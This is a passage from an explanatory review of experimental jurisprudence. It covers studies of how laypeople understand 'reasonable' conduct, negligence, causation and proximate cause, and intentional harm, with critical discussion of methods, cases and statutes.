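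| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety (%) | 12.8 | 31.6 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

The mean reasonable amount fell between the mean average and mean ideal amounts for eleven of the thirteen questions, and so did the mean legally reasonable amount. If it were equally likely to fall below, between or above those two means, it would be expected to fall between them for only about four questions. One exception was the carmaker's safety spending, where participants thought the reasonable share was well above the ideal share. This is hard to explain on any of the four accounts. In two smaller experiments, Tobia used Bear and Knobe's original twenty questions, on topics such as vegetables, lies and phone-checking. By his count, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of them, and the legally reasonable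 amount for 18.

These results are evidence against the view that people use "reasonable" to mean just "average". They are weaker evidence that each person combines the average with the ideal, because no participant gave all three numbers (average, ideal and reasonable). Suppose half of the people asked about a reasonable trial delay gave what they took to be the average, 17 weeks, and the other half gave the ideal, 7 weeks. The mean answer would be 12 weeks, even though nobody had combined the two. To rule this out, researchers would need to look at individual answers or ask the same people for all three estimates.

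A person could also arrive at an intermediate amount without thinking about the average. Tobia notes that someone who always allowed 20% of slack from the ideal would not be applying a hybrid standard. That person's answers would still tend to fall on the same side of the ideal as the average. To distinguish the two, one can test whether the average helps predict the reasonable amount once the ideal is known. It did for the legally reasonable amounts, though the ideal had more influence. For the plain "reasonable" amounts in the same experiment, the average made no significant difference after Tobia corrected for the number of tests he had run. That analysis used only thirteen questions, so it could easily have missed a real contribution. Even so, it leaves the case for the hybrid account weaker for "reasonable" than for "legally reasonable".

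Tobia also considers the possibility that people disagree about the ideal and report a compromise between the ideals they find plausible. He replies that such compromises should fall on either side of the mean ideal about equally often, but the reasonable amounts mostly fell on the same side as the average.

The pattern, whatever its explanation, concerns amounts, but a court has to judge conduct. Someone who thinks ten weeks is a reasonable wait for a trial does not necessarily think fourteen weeks is unreasonable.

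### The same pattern in nine countries out of ten

Lawyers outside the English-speaking world have long used other figures for a similar purpose. French law had the *bon père de famille*, or "good father of the family", until France replaced him with the "reasonable" person in 2014. Finding the hybrid pattern in translations of "reasonable" would suggest that it is not a quirk of the English word.

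Tobia and colleagues gave 33 of the same questions to 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. Each person estimated either average, ideal or legally reasonable amounts. This time the researchers compared medians, which extreme answers distort less. In the United States, the median legally reasonable amount was between the other two medians for 94% of the questions. In the other countries, the figure ranged from 85% in Brazil to 100% in Lithuania, except in India, where it was 30%.

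These percentages include ties. For example, the American medians for a landlord's notice were all 24 hours, which counts in favour of the hybrid account but provides no evidence about blending. When the researchers excluded ties, the percentage dropped to 48.5% in Lithuania and to zero in India, but stayed above 50% in the other eight countries.

The Indian answers were odd in other ways. For instance, the median "ideal" percentage of pupils who suffer bullying was higher than the median "average" percentage. Many participants probably misread the questions, or the translation misled them. That is a good reason to distrust the Indian data, but it would take a better sample to show that the pattern holds in India. The remaining evidence comes from six European countries and three in the Americas, and the samples differed a great deal. The Colombians averaged 22 years old and took part for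 extra credit, while the Dutch averaged 46 and came from a commercial panel.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that reasonableness has a "conceptual core" that many languages and legal systems share, but the core they found is limited. People in different countries disagreed about the amounts, with medians of 20 loud events a year in Italy and 10 in the United States, and the study does not show that they gave the average and the ideal similar weight.

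The Polish part of the study also included 53 legal experts. Their legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 85% of the questions, compared with 97% for Polish laypeople. The two groups differed on a lawyer's fee, where laypeople's medians were 73 for the average, 40 for the reasonable and 25 for the ideal, and the experts' were 90, 50 and 50. The experts were also divided into three groups, so each of their medians is based on about eighteen people, too few to tell whether the gap between 85% and 97% reflects legal training or chance.

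### How people use the word

These surveys ask about things people hardly ever discuss, such as the reasonable number of lies to tell in a week. Records of ordinary speech avoid this problem. Baumgartner and Kneer (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish purely descriptive words, such as "large" and "yellow", from evaluative ones, such as "good", "cruel" and "wise". An intermediate class held words like "rainy", which describe something but often suggest that it is good or bad. They then applied the classifier to Reddit comments containing "reasonable". According to Tobia and colleagues, it classed 53% of the uses as evaluative, 30% as intermediate and 17% as purely descriptive.

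People who call something reasonable usually approve of it, at least mildly. This is further evidence against a purely statistical meaning. It doesn't help us decide between the moral and hybrid accounts, since someone can approve of a price because it is close to what other shops charge.

Legal usage seems slightly different. Nyarko and Sanga (2022) used a statistical model to find the words that appear in contexts most similar to those of "reasonable". In ordinary texts these included "valid", "prudent" and "sensible", and in judicial opinions "rational", "justifiable" and "realistic". Nyarko and Sanga suggest that judges use "reasonable" for a wider range of conduct, including some that is less than ideal. A few similar words are weak evidence for this, but it fits with negligence law, which requires ordinary care, not the best possible care.

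### Custom against cost in invented lawsuits

Tobia's experiments did not vary what was common, so they could show only that "reasonable" amounts are correlated with average ones. Jaeger varied it directly, and also gave participants the numbers needed for the Hand formula, which real jurors rarely get.

In his first experiment, 99 Americans recruited online acted as jurors in four lawsuits against companies. In each, the company had considered and rejected a precaution, and someone got hurt as a result. Participants read Delaware's instruction on negligence and had to answer a question about it correctly before continuing. At the end of each case, they learned whether 10% or 90% of companies in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and whether it cost half the expected loss or 1.5 times the expected loss. Each participant saw all four combinations, one per case, in a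 random assignment.

Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were in it. Jaeger combined the two into what he calls a 21-point scale, running from complete confidence that the company was not negligent to complete confidence that it was. In a second experiment, with 111 new participants, he made the price difference far larger. The hay-drying machine, for example, now cost either $5,555 or $450,000, while the expected loss stayed at $50,000. The 95% intervals below follow from the test statistics he reports.

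| What changed | Experiment 1: change in negligence rating | Experiment 2: change in negligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of others would take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 (3.4 to 6.6) | 3.02 (1.5 to 4.6) |
| Precaution costs less than the expected loss, instead of more | 1.11 (−0.3 to 2.6) | −0.18 (−1.5 to 1.1) |

Custom made a clear difference. In the first experiment, participants found the company negligent in 77% of cases when most others would have taken the precaution and in 49% when few would have. Each person judged several cases and might have noticed the percentage changing and guessed that it was supposed to matter, so Jaeger also analyzed only the first case each person judged. The gap remained, with 32 of 43 people finding negligence in the 90% version and 23 of 56 in the 10% version.

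Whether a precaution was worth its cost had no statistically significant effect on ratings in either experiment (p = .13 in the first). Jaeger concludes that participants were "entirely unaffected" by it, which is a stronger claim than his data support. The first experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 1.1 points, and about an 80% chance of detecting one of roughly 2 points or more.

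The second experiment is more informative, because the price differed by a factor of 81 and the estimate was still slightly below zero. Its interval excludes any effect much larger than 1 point. Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that cost mattered as much as custom in these cases, but they do not rule out an effect of up to about a point. Jaeger also warns that a null result cannot show that economic considerations never matter.

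The experiments don't show that people ignore danger, because the vignettes varied the price of the precaution but kept the risk and the size of the loss the same. A 1960s study by Edward Green varied other parts of the Hand formula, in a case about a child who fell into an unattended swimming pool. Green changed the height of the fence, the number of children living nearby and the seriousness of the injury. According to Jaeger, several factors in the Hand formula affected people's judgments. People may well expect more care where the risk is greater without calculating whether a precaution costs less than the loss it would prevent.

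Tobia and colleagues raise another objection on behalf of the economic account. The instruction defines negligence as a lack of "ordinary care" and mentions the "ordinarily prudent" person, which is likely to make jurors think about custom. Economic information might have more influence under an instruction that said only "reasonable". They concede, however, that the Delaware wording is representative of what juries hear. This makes it a fair choice for predicting verdicts, though it is less neutral for finding out what "reasonable" means by itself.

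The companies' behaviour may also have hidden an effect of cost. In each printed case, the company reviewed the relevant information, met with consultants and then decided against the precaution. Earlier experiments by Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors often punished companies for explicitly weighing safety against money. If Jaeger's participants reacted the same way, they might have held the decision against the company regardless of how the precaution's cost compared with its benefit.

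Jaeger first tried the materials on a small class of students taking a joint degree in law and economics, and almost all of them followed the Hand formula. He gives no figures, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the cost information was clear enough for people with training to use.

The reason custom mattered is less clear. In the vignettes, 90% of companies would have taken the precaution "given all of the information available at the time". A participant might infer that the precaution was affordable and the danger obvious, since so many informed companies would have taken it. Custom would then be evidence of reasonable care, as it was for Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*, without being part of what "reasonable" means. Alternatively, people may think that a company owes its neighbours the care they have come to expect from companies like it. Jaeger's experiments cannot separate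 these explanations, because ratings would rise with the percentage under either one.

Custom and cost together also left many verdicts unexplained. When few others would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it would save, 42% of participants still found the company negligent. Only 19 of the 99 participants followed custom in all four of their cases, and 5 followed the Hand formula in all four. About six would have matched each pattern by chance.

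### How common does a precaution have to be?

If jurors compare a defendant with other people, they might compare him with the typical person or with the most careful people they know. The *Restatement* discusses a pedestrian who slips on a banana peel she failed to notice. Suppose 25% of pedestrians would have seen it. She did as well as most people, so she was not negligent by the standard of the average person. Jaeger calls the more demanding standard aspirational, and provisionally sets it at the level of the most careful tenth of the population. She was negligent by that standard, because a quarter of pedestrians would have avoided the fall.

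In two further experiments, Jaeger tested which standard people use by telling participants that 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of others would have avoided the accident. Findings of negligence should jump at around 50% if people use the average, and at around 10% if they use an aspirational standard.

He found no clear jump in either. In a study of 60 people judging companies, mean ratings rose from 10.9 when nobody else would have taken the precaution to 12.0 when 25% would have and 15.8 when 90% would have. In a study of 53 people judging individuals, most of whom had failed to see, hear, remember or react to something, the mean ratings for the five percentages were 6.6, 6.8, 9.0, 9.9 and 13.7. We would expect a steady rise if people treat custom as a matter of degree, but it could also appear if each person has a sharp cut-off at a different percentage.

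Individual participants' verdicts give some support to the second possibility. Of the 53 people judging individuals, 18 switched to "negligent" above 25%, as the average standard implies, and only 4 switched earlier. Of the 60 judging companies, 5 fitted the average standard and 10 the aspirational one. Jaeger suggests that the law might reasonably demand more of a considered decision than of a split-second reaction. We can't tell from this comparison whether laypeople already do so, because the two experiments also differed in whether the defendant was a company or a person, and other research has found that jurors expect more of companies.

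### Does a bad outcome make conduct seem unreasonable?

People tend to judge the same care as less reasonable when harm follows. On all four accounts the outcome should be irrelevant, because learning it does not change the care someone took. In a 1996 study by LaBine and LaBine, mock jurors read about therapists dealing with a potentially dangerous patient. When the patient became violent, 24% of them found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when he did not and 9% when the story left out the outcome. They also rated the therapists' actions as less reasonable when the patient became violent. Tobia and colleagues, who describe the study, cite a 2022 chapter by the philosopher Markus Kneer as further evidence of this effect.

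Hindsight is probably part of the explanation. In Kneer and Skoczeń's strawberry farm study, people who read that the river had flooded thought that a flood had been more likely all along. A higher probability calls for more care on almost any account of reasonableness. Suppose a juror applies the Hand formula correctly but, because of the hay fire, overestimates the added risk as 2% instead of 1%. The expected loss doubles to $100,000, and a company that declined to buy a $75,000 machine is now negligent.

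If that is all that happens, the outcome effect is a mistake about probability, and we learn little from it about the concept of reasonableness. Kneer considers the other possibility, that the ordinary concept is itself sensitive to outcomes, and the subtitle of his chapter refers to an "outcome-sensitive folk concept of reasonable". Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman suggest that people might judge this way without being confused, because punishing someone for a bad result can teach them to be more careful, even when the punisher can't see exactly what they did wrong.

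This is a better argument for making people pay for the harm they cause than for calling their conduct unreasonable. Under strict liability, a legal system can hold people liable however careful they were, without judging their conduct unreasonable. Tobia and colleagues point out that outcomes also affect judgments of knowledge, responsibility and liability, so a general habit of judging in hindsight is a somewhat more plausible explanation than a special feature of the concept of reasonableness.

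Outcomes may also have affected Jaeger's results. All of his cases ended in an injury, and many participants found negligence even when nobody else would have taken the precaution. They had been instructed that "the mere fact that an accident occurred" is not enough, but Jaeger suspects that some of them applied something close to strict liability anyway. A version of the hay case in which the barn never caught fire would help show how much of the blame came from the fire.

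## What do people count as the cause of a harm?

A person who acts unreasonably is liable for an injury only if the act caused it. Common-law courts usually decide causation in two steps. They first ask whether the act was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If it was, they ask whether it was also a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to justify liability.

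### One accident through both steps

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) begins with a New York case, *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928). Just before Christmas 1924, a shopkeeper, William Markowitz, sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy, although state law banned sales to anyone under sixteen. The boy's mother tried to return it, but Markowitz refused, so she hid it. Six months later her son found the rifle, and he and a friend took turns shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. One shot went through a hole behind the target and blinded seven-year-old Charles Henningsen in his left eye.

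The sale passes the first step, the but-for test, because without it the boy would not have had that rifle. But the same is true of the mother's choice of hiding place, the hole in the door, Charles's decision to play on the cellar steps, and even the births of everyone involved, since each was also a but-for cause. The test rules out irrelevant events, but it leaves far too many causes for the law to impose liability for every one.

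At the second step, Markowitz argued that his sale was not the proximate cause because other people's actions came between the sale and the injury. The court disagreed and awarded $23,000 in damages, reasoning that the "active force" Markowitz had set in motion had not yet "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". Knobe and Shapiro doubt that anyone could decide a case with this test. Joseph Beale, the Harvard scholar who devised it, had applied it to a very similar example and reached the opposite result.

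Other courts ask whether the act led directly to the harm, or whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In an example from Güver and Kneer (2023), *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, a golfer carelessly breaks someone's nose, and lightning kills the injured person on the way to hospital. The swing is a but-for cause of the death, but not a proximate cause under either test.

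The but-for test can also leave out obvious causes. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, each large enough to destroy it. Neither is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned down without it, but laypeople and lawyers usually say that both fires caused the damage. Courts make an exception for such cases, often by asking whether each event was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In a 1902 Massachusetts case, two motorcyclists sped past a horse on either side and frightened it, injuring the plaintiff. The court held both motorcyclists liable.

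### Rule-breakers and pointless rules

People outside court also pick out a few causes from many necessary conditions. We say that a dropped match caused a forest fire, not the oxygen in the air. Psychologists call this causal selection and have found that it depends partly on whether someone did something wrong.

In a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith take the last two pens, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

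The professor's action was no rarer than the assistant's, so rarity cannot explain the difference. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two follow-up studies. In one, the story allowed professors to take pens, and people were less inclined to call the professor the cause. In the other, professors always took pens against the rules, while assistants were allowed to take them but never did. Participants still mostly picked the professor as the cause.

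An earlier experiment by Mark Alicke (1992) suggested that even a person's motives could affect whether people see him as the cause of a harm. In the experiment's scenario, a driver speeds home and hits another car. Participants rated him as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. Alicke argued that we want to blame the driver more when he is hiding cocaine, so we exaggerate his part in the accident to justify the blame. Güver and Kneer report that Justin Sytsma has since suggested another explanation. Participants may have assumed that the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which would be relevant to the crash. When Sytsma held driving ability fixed, the effect disappeared.

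Güver and Kneer looked for a kind of wrongdoing that could not be relevant in this way. In their scenario, Mark is rollerblading on a path behind a pedestrian, Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside, and Mark crashes into her. One version mentions no rule. In the others, Mark breaks a rule that bans rollerblading on the path, requires rollerbladers to wear a helmet, or requires them to wear a grey T-shirt. Participants rated their agreement that "Mark caused the accident" from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 220 participants after exclusions, and the second had 284. Before reading about the crash, participants in the second experiment also rated whether Mark could reasonably have foreseen an accident.

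| Rule that Mark broke | Rise in causal rating, experiment 1 | Rise in causal rating, experiment 2 | Rise in foreseeability, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollerblading | 1.50 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| No rollerblading without a helmet | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| No rollerblading without a grey T-shirt | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.05 (not significant) |

The figures are differences from the version without a rule, in standard deviations. Even the T-shirt rule made Mark seem clearly more of a cause, although it did not make an accident seem more foreseeable. Ratings of blame and deserved punishment also rose. Güver and Kneer found the same pattern in two further studies with other stories, and regard the effect of the silly rule as a bias.

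The effect of the T-shirt rule is hard to justify, but the wording of the story may explain some of it. Participants read that Mark, in his blue T-shirt, was "thus not allowed to be on the path". He could have obeyed the rule by changing his shirt, which would not have prevented the crash, or by staying off the path, which would have. Participants who thought of the second option had a reason to see his rule-breaking as relevant. In a cleaner test, the wrong shirt would lead to a small fine but not a ban from the path.

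### A model of causal selection

Several psychologists have tried to measure how strongly people see each event as a cause. Barbara Spellman (1997) proposed that people credit each event in a series according to how much it raised the probability of the outcome, so the order of events matters. Suppose a player wins a prize if two coins both land heads. Her chance of winning is 25% before the flips, 50% after the first coin lands heads and 100% after the second does. The second flip added 50 percentage points and the first only 25, so the second should get more credit, even though she needed both. By the same logic, the last careless act before an accident could seem more causal than an earlier one that was just as necessary.

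Under Spellman's measure, an unlikely event also counts as more of a cause than a likely one, because it can raise the probability of the outcome more. This fits the example of the match and the oxygen. But according to Icard and colleagues, no measure they found, including Spellman's, could account for all the known effects of abnormality, so they proposed a new one.

They start from the idea that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone. We more readily imagine normal events than abnormal ones. "Normal" here blends what usually happens with what ought to happen, as it did in Bear and Knobe's study of amounts. Suppose we want to know whether some event C caused an outcome. If C was abnormal, we tend to imagine that it did not happen, and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. This tests whether C was necessary. If C was normal, we tend to imagine it happening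 while other details vary, and ask whether the outcome would still follow. This tests whether C was sufficient. The model combines the two tests:

causal strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is the probability that we imagine C happening, so it is high for normal events and low for abnormal ones.

In one story the researchers used, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room at nine o'clock and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is supposed to be there in both versions of the story. Billy is supposed to be there in one, but in the other his boss has told him to stay away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of imagining someone in the room is 0.8 if they are supposed to be there and 0.2 if they are not.

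In the conjunctive case, the detector goes off only if both people are in the room. Billy's arrival was necessary, so its necessity is 1. It was sufficient only if Suzy came too, so its sufficiency is 0.8.

- Billy allowed in: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84
- Billy told to stay away: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

In the disjunctive case, one person is enough to set off the detector, so the sufficiency of Billy's arrival is 1. Its necessity is 0 because Suzy was there anyway.

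- Billy allowed in: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- Billy told to stay away: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

When Billy breaks the rule, we think more about what would have happened without him. This makes him seem more of a cause in the conjunctive case, where the detector would have stayed silent, and less of one in the disjunctive case, where it would have gone off anyway.

The drop in the disjunctive case was a new prediction, and Icard and colleagues tested it in two experiments with four stories each. In the first, which had 426 participants after exclusions, the abnormal act broke a rule. In the second, which had 370, the abnormal event was merely unlikely. Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person or event caused the outcome.

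| Case | Model, with the numbers above | Mean rating, rule-breaking | Mean rating, unlikely event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, normal | 0.84 | 3.37 | 4.58 |
| Both needed, abnormal | 0.96 | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| Either enough, normal | 0.80 | 4.18 | 4.67 |
| Either enough, abnormal | 0.20 | 3.25 | 3.89 |

The ratings moved in the predicted direction in both experiments, but the sizes of the changes fit the model less well. In the model, when P(C) falls, the disjunctive score drops by the same amount, and the conjunctive score rises by that amount times 1 − P(A), where A is the other event. The rise can therefore never be larger than the drop. In participants' ratings, the rise was larger than the drop, especially for rule-breaking (2.24 points against 0.93). Icard and colleagues claim only that the model gets the directions right, and points on an agreement scale need not be proportional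 to the model's scores. Still, the mismatch suggests that the model is incomplete.

The model also explains why one person's behaviour can affect how much someone else seems to have caused an outcome. When the detector needs two people, Suzy's score falls from 0.84 to 0.36 if Billy was not supposed to be there, because we less readily imagine him being there to help. When one person is enough, her score stays at 0.80. An earlier study using the same story found this pattern in people's ratings.

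### Are people just expressing blame?

Alicke's explanation is simpler, and it accounts well for the pens and the speeding driver. It is harder to reconcile with the disjunctive case, where the wrongdoer seems less of a cause. If people exaggerated a wrongdoer's role to justify blaming him, they should have rated him as more of a cause.

Knobe and Shapiro add an example in which nobody is to blame for the outcome. Bill steals the right-hand bookend of a pair from a friend, and the next day his wife Sue, who doesn't know about the theft, buys the left-hand one. People were less inclined to say that Sue caused the couple to own the pair when Bill had stolen his bookend than when he had bought it. Unlikely events pose a similar problem for Alicke. If a player wins a game only when a dice roll succeeds and a coin lands heads, the coin seems less of a cause when the roll was unlikely to succeed,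 even though there is nobody to blame.

Blame may still have some influence on causal judgments. In the experiment on rule-breaking, the rise was smallest in the one story with a good outcome, in which the wrongdoing helped to start a car. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good. Knobe and Shapiro also accept that people sometimes adjust their causal judgments to fit the blame they want to assign. In Güver and Kneer's first experiment, ratings of how far Mark caused the accident correlated strongly with ratings of his blame (r = 0.84), but the correlation does not show which judgment influenced the other.

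Some researchers think the disagreement is partly about what "caused" means. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "Mark caused the accident" can describe a physical process or mean that Mark is accountable for the accident. Sytsma goes further and holds that "caused" ordinarily means something close to "is responsible for", so people are not mistaken when they take relevant rules into account. On his view the T-shirt rule still should not matter, so Güver and Kneer consider their results a problem for him. The disjunctive results are good evidence that people do more than express blame when they name a cause, but they do not show that blame has no effect.

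### Does proximate cause follow ordinary judgment?

Lawyers have had a similar argument about proximate cause for a century. Formalists, as Knobe and Shapiro call them, think a judge who identifies a proximate cause is describing a fact about the world, which then helps settle who is liable. Realists think the judge first decides who ought to pay and then calls that person's act the proximate cause.

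Knobe and Shapiro propose a position in between. A judge first considers whether the defendant's act was abnormal, for example because it was wrong. That affects whether the act seems to be the cause, which affects whether the defendant should be liable. The reasoning is not circular, because it starts with a moral judgment about the act and ends with one about who should pay. In states where spouses cannot sue each other for negligence, a drunk driver who runs over his wife may owe her nothing, but no judge would deny that his driving was the proximate cause of her injuries. Knobe and Shapiro argue that their account can explain this and that realists cannot.

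To reduce the risk of picking cases that suited them, they tested the proposal on cases from *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a leading treatise that takes the realist side. Their model implies that when a later act combines with the defendant's carelessness, the act should relieve the defendant of liability only if it was more abnormal than the carelessness.

Many cases fit the idea that a wrongdoer is less likely to be liable for a later harm when someone else's conduct was worse. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a careless driver broke a man's hip and a doctor then allegedly treated it badly, but the driver remained liable for the further harm. In *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a railway worker went into hospital with a hernia, and the surgeon mistook him for another patient and operated on the wrong side. The court held that the railway was not liable for the surgeon's mistake. Hart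 and Honoré argued that ordinary negligence is not fully voluntary, whereas gross negligence is so abnormal that it breaks the causal chain. Knobe and Shapiro find it more natural to say that the surgeon's conduct was simply worse than the railway's.

This is a fairly loose test, because Knobe and Shapiro relied on their own ranking of the acts instead of asking laypeople to rank them. For instance, they judge that the mother's poor hiding place in *Henningsen* was about as abnormal as the illegal sale. Someone who thought the hiding place was more abnormal would predict the opposite verdict. Their treatment of simultaneous fires is looser still. An 1898 Wisconsin court held that a railway was not liable for a fire because a second fire, of unknown origin, would have destroyed the property anyway. Most American courts would allow liability. Knobe and Shapiro can explain both results only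 by leaving open which of two definitions of "superseding" matches the ordinary concept of one cause superseding another.

They also admit that some cases do not fit. A hotel that left its safe unlocked was liable when a burglar took a guest's jewellery, although burglary is worse than carelessness. They suggest that people readily imagine wrongdoing when someone's duty is to guard against it, but they cite no experiment that tests this. In another case, a railway brakeman fell while repairing a defective coupling between two carriages. The railway was not liable, although falling is less abnormal than running a train with a defective coupling. Here they appeal to policy instead, saying that liability would make the railway the insurer of everything that happened to him during the repair.

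Anthony Sebok (2021), in Jotwell's *Beware of Strangers Bearing Gifts*, replies that tort lawyers already have a better principle. Under the risk rule, which the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopts, a defendant is liable only for harm from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In Sebok's example, an adult carelessly gives a child a loaded handgun, and the child, without being careless, drops it and breaks someone's toe. The adult is not liable, because the danger of giving a child a loaded gun is that someone will get shot, not its weight. Comparing abnormality seems to give the wrong answer, since it is normal for a child to drop things.

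The risk rule also easily handles both cases that Knobe and Shapiro found difficult. The risk of theft is what makes it careless to leave a safe unlocked, but the risk of a fall during repairs is probably not what makes a bad coupling dangerous. The rule does less well with an 1888 case in which a town left a dangerous hole and someone deliberately pushed the plaintiff into it. The danger of a hole is that people fall in, and the plaintiff did, yet the court did not hold the town liable. To reach that result, a defender of the risk rule would have to describe the risk more narrowly, as falling in by accident. Knobe and Shapiro can explain the result by saying that the push was far worse than leaving the hole.

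The two sides may be partly describing different things. *Proximate Cause Decoded*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that proximate cause is two doctrines, one for cases with multiple causes and one for cases with multiple risks. Knobe and Shapiro's account is strongest for cases with multiple causes, while Sebok's handgun case involves multiple risks. Sebok adds that disputes about superseding causes now matter less, partly because courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers. Knobe and Shapiro say in a footnote that their proposal matches the *Restatement*'s rule, since a reasonable person takes normal risks into account, but the handgun case suggests that it matches only some of the time.

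Felipe Jiménez objects to the method itself in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*, using proximate cause as his test case. He accepts that legal concepts depend on how people understand them, but denies that the people who matter are the general population. His objection is weaker against claims about how jurors will apply the word "cause" than against claims about what proximate cause is.

### "Because of" and "results from" in statutes

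Many statutes use causal phrases without defining them. The US Supreme Court says it gives these phrases their ordinary meaning, which it has usually taken to require but-for causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Burrage faced at least twenty years in prison if the death "result[ed] from" the heroin. Medical experts said that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court appealed to "the common understanding of causation" and held that contributing to the death was not enough.

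The but-for reading also matters in employment law. Suppose a firm dismisses a sixty-year-old partly because of his age and partly because of poor sales, and would have dismissed him for poor sales alone. On this reading, the firm did not dismiss him "because of" his age.

*Ordinary Causation* (Macleod, 2019) tested the Court's claim by studying how jury-eligible laypeople understand such language. Some standards that the Court had rejected as contrary to ordinary intuitions matched those intuitions better than the standard it chose. This held for how people use the words, how they think about causation and what they think is morally right. Macleod concludes that the results raise serious concerns about the outcomes of recent criminal and tort cases.

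The motion-detector experiments support the same conclusion, although Icard and colleagues did not design them to test legal language. When one person was enough to set off the detector, Billy was not a but-for cause, because Suzy was there too. Yet across the stories about rule-breaking, participants gave a person who had broken no rule a mean rating of 4.18 when either act was enough and 3.37 when both were necessary. Being a but-for cause evidently did not make someone seem more of a cause. However, these ratings are close to the middle of the scale, and the question used the word "caused" instead of "because of" or "results from".

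The Court has also justified its reading by tradition. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, argues that the Court now assumes but-for causation whenever a statute contains any causal language, and presents this as an "ancient" principle of the common law. She says the assumption dates to 2013 and was not certain until 2020, and that the Court's own cases from the past forty years disprove the claim of a long tradition. The but-for test may still be a good choice for some statutes, for example because it makes long mandatory sentences harder to impose, but that argument does not rest on ordinary meaning or tradition.

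## When do people say that harm was done intentionally?

Someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, a lesser crime or no crime, depending largely on their state of mind at the time. The mental state that a crime requires is called its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Jurors usually have to infer the defendant's state of mind from what the defendant did and the circumstances.

### Four mental states and one act

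American criminal codes used to describe guilty states of mind in many confusing, overlapping terms. The Model Penal Code, published by the American Law Institute in 1962, reduced them to four. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether laypeople draw the same distinctions, using stories about a man named John. In one, John drops some wooden planks on a bike trail and leaves them there, and two cyclists crash. Depending on his state of mind, his act could fall into any of the Code's four categories.

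| Mental state | The Code's test | John and the planks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He wants cyclists to crash |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants to get on with his carpentry, but is practically certain that cyclists will crash |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He wants to get on with his carpentry, and ignores a substantial risk that cyclists will crash |
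| Negligence | He is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | He doesn't notice that the planks have fallen |

Purpose depends on what John wants. Knowledge and recklessness differ mainly in how likely he thinks a crash is, and if he is negligent, he has not noticed the risk. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence requires more than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable for damages.

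The Code does not give percentages for "practically certain" or "substantial". In 2000 the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The court wrote that the risk of death is substantial even though the odds are no higher than one in six.

Some American states use "intentionally" to mean purposely, although it is not one of the four terms. The word matters much more in England, where murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. In *R v Moloney* (1985), a soldier shot his stepfather in a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on what intent means and to "leave it to the jury's good sense", unless explanation was strictly necessary. Güver and Kneer note that English courts hold that the legal meaning of "intention"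 is its ordinary meaning.

Since *R v Woollin* (1998), if a defendant may not have been aiming at death or serious injury, judges have told jurors that they may find intention only if that result was virtually certain and the defendant realized it was. In most other cases, jurors apply the ordinary concept of intention.

### The chairman who did not care about the environment

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a fictional company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In the second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

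Most people who read the first version (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally. Yet in both versions he foresaw the side effect and did not care about it.

The 82% do not clearly disagree with criminal law. The chairman acted knowingly under the Code, which treats both knowing and purposeful killings as murder. An English jury could also find that he intended a harm he knew was virtually certain. The lay answer conflicts with the law only where a crime requires purpose. For example, the Code generally requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime, so a shopkeeper who merely knows that a customer plans to use a purchase in a crime is usually not an accomplice.

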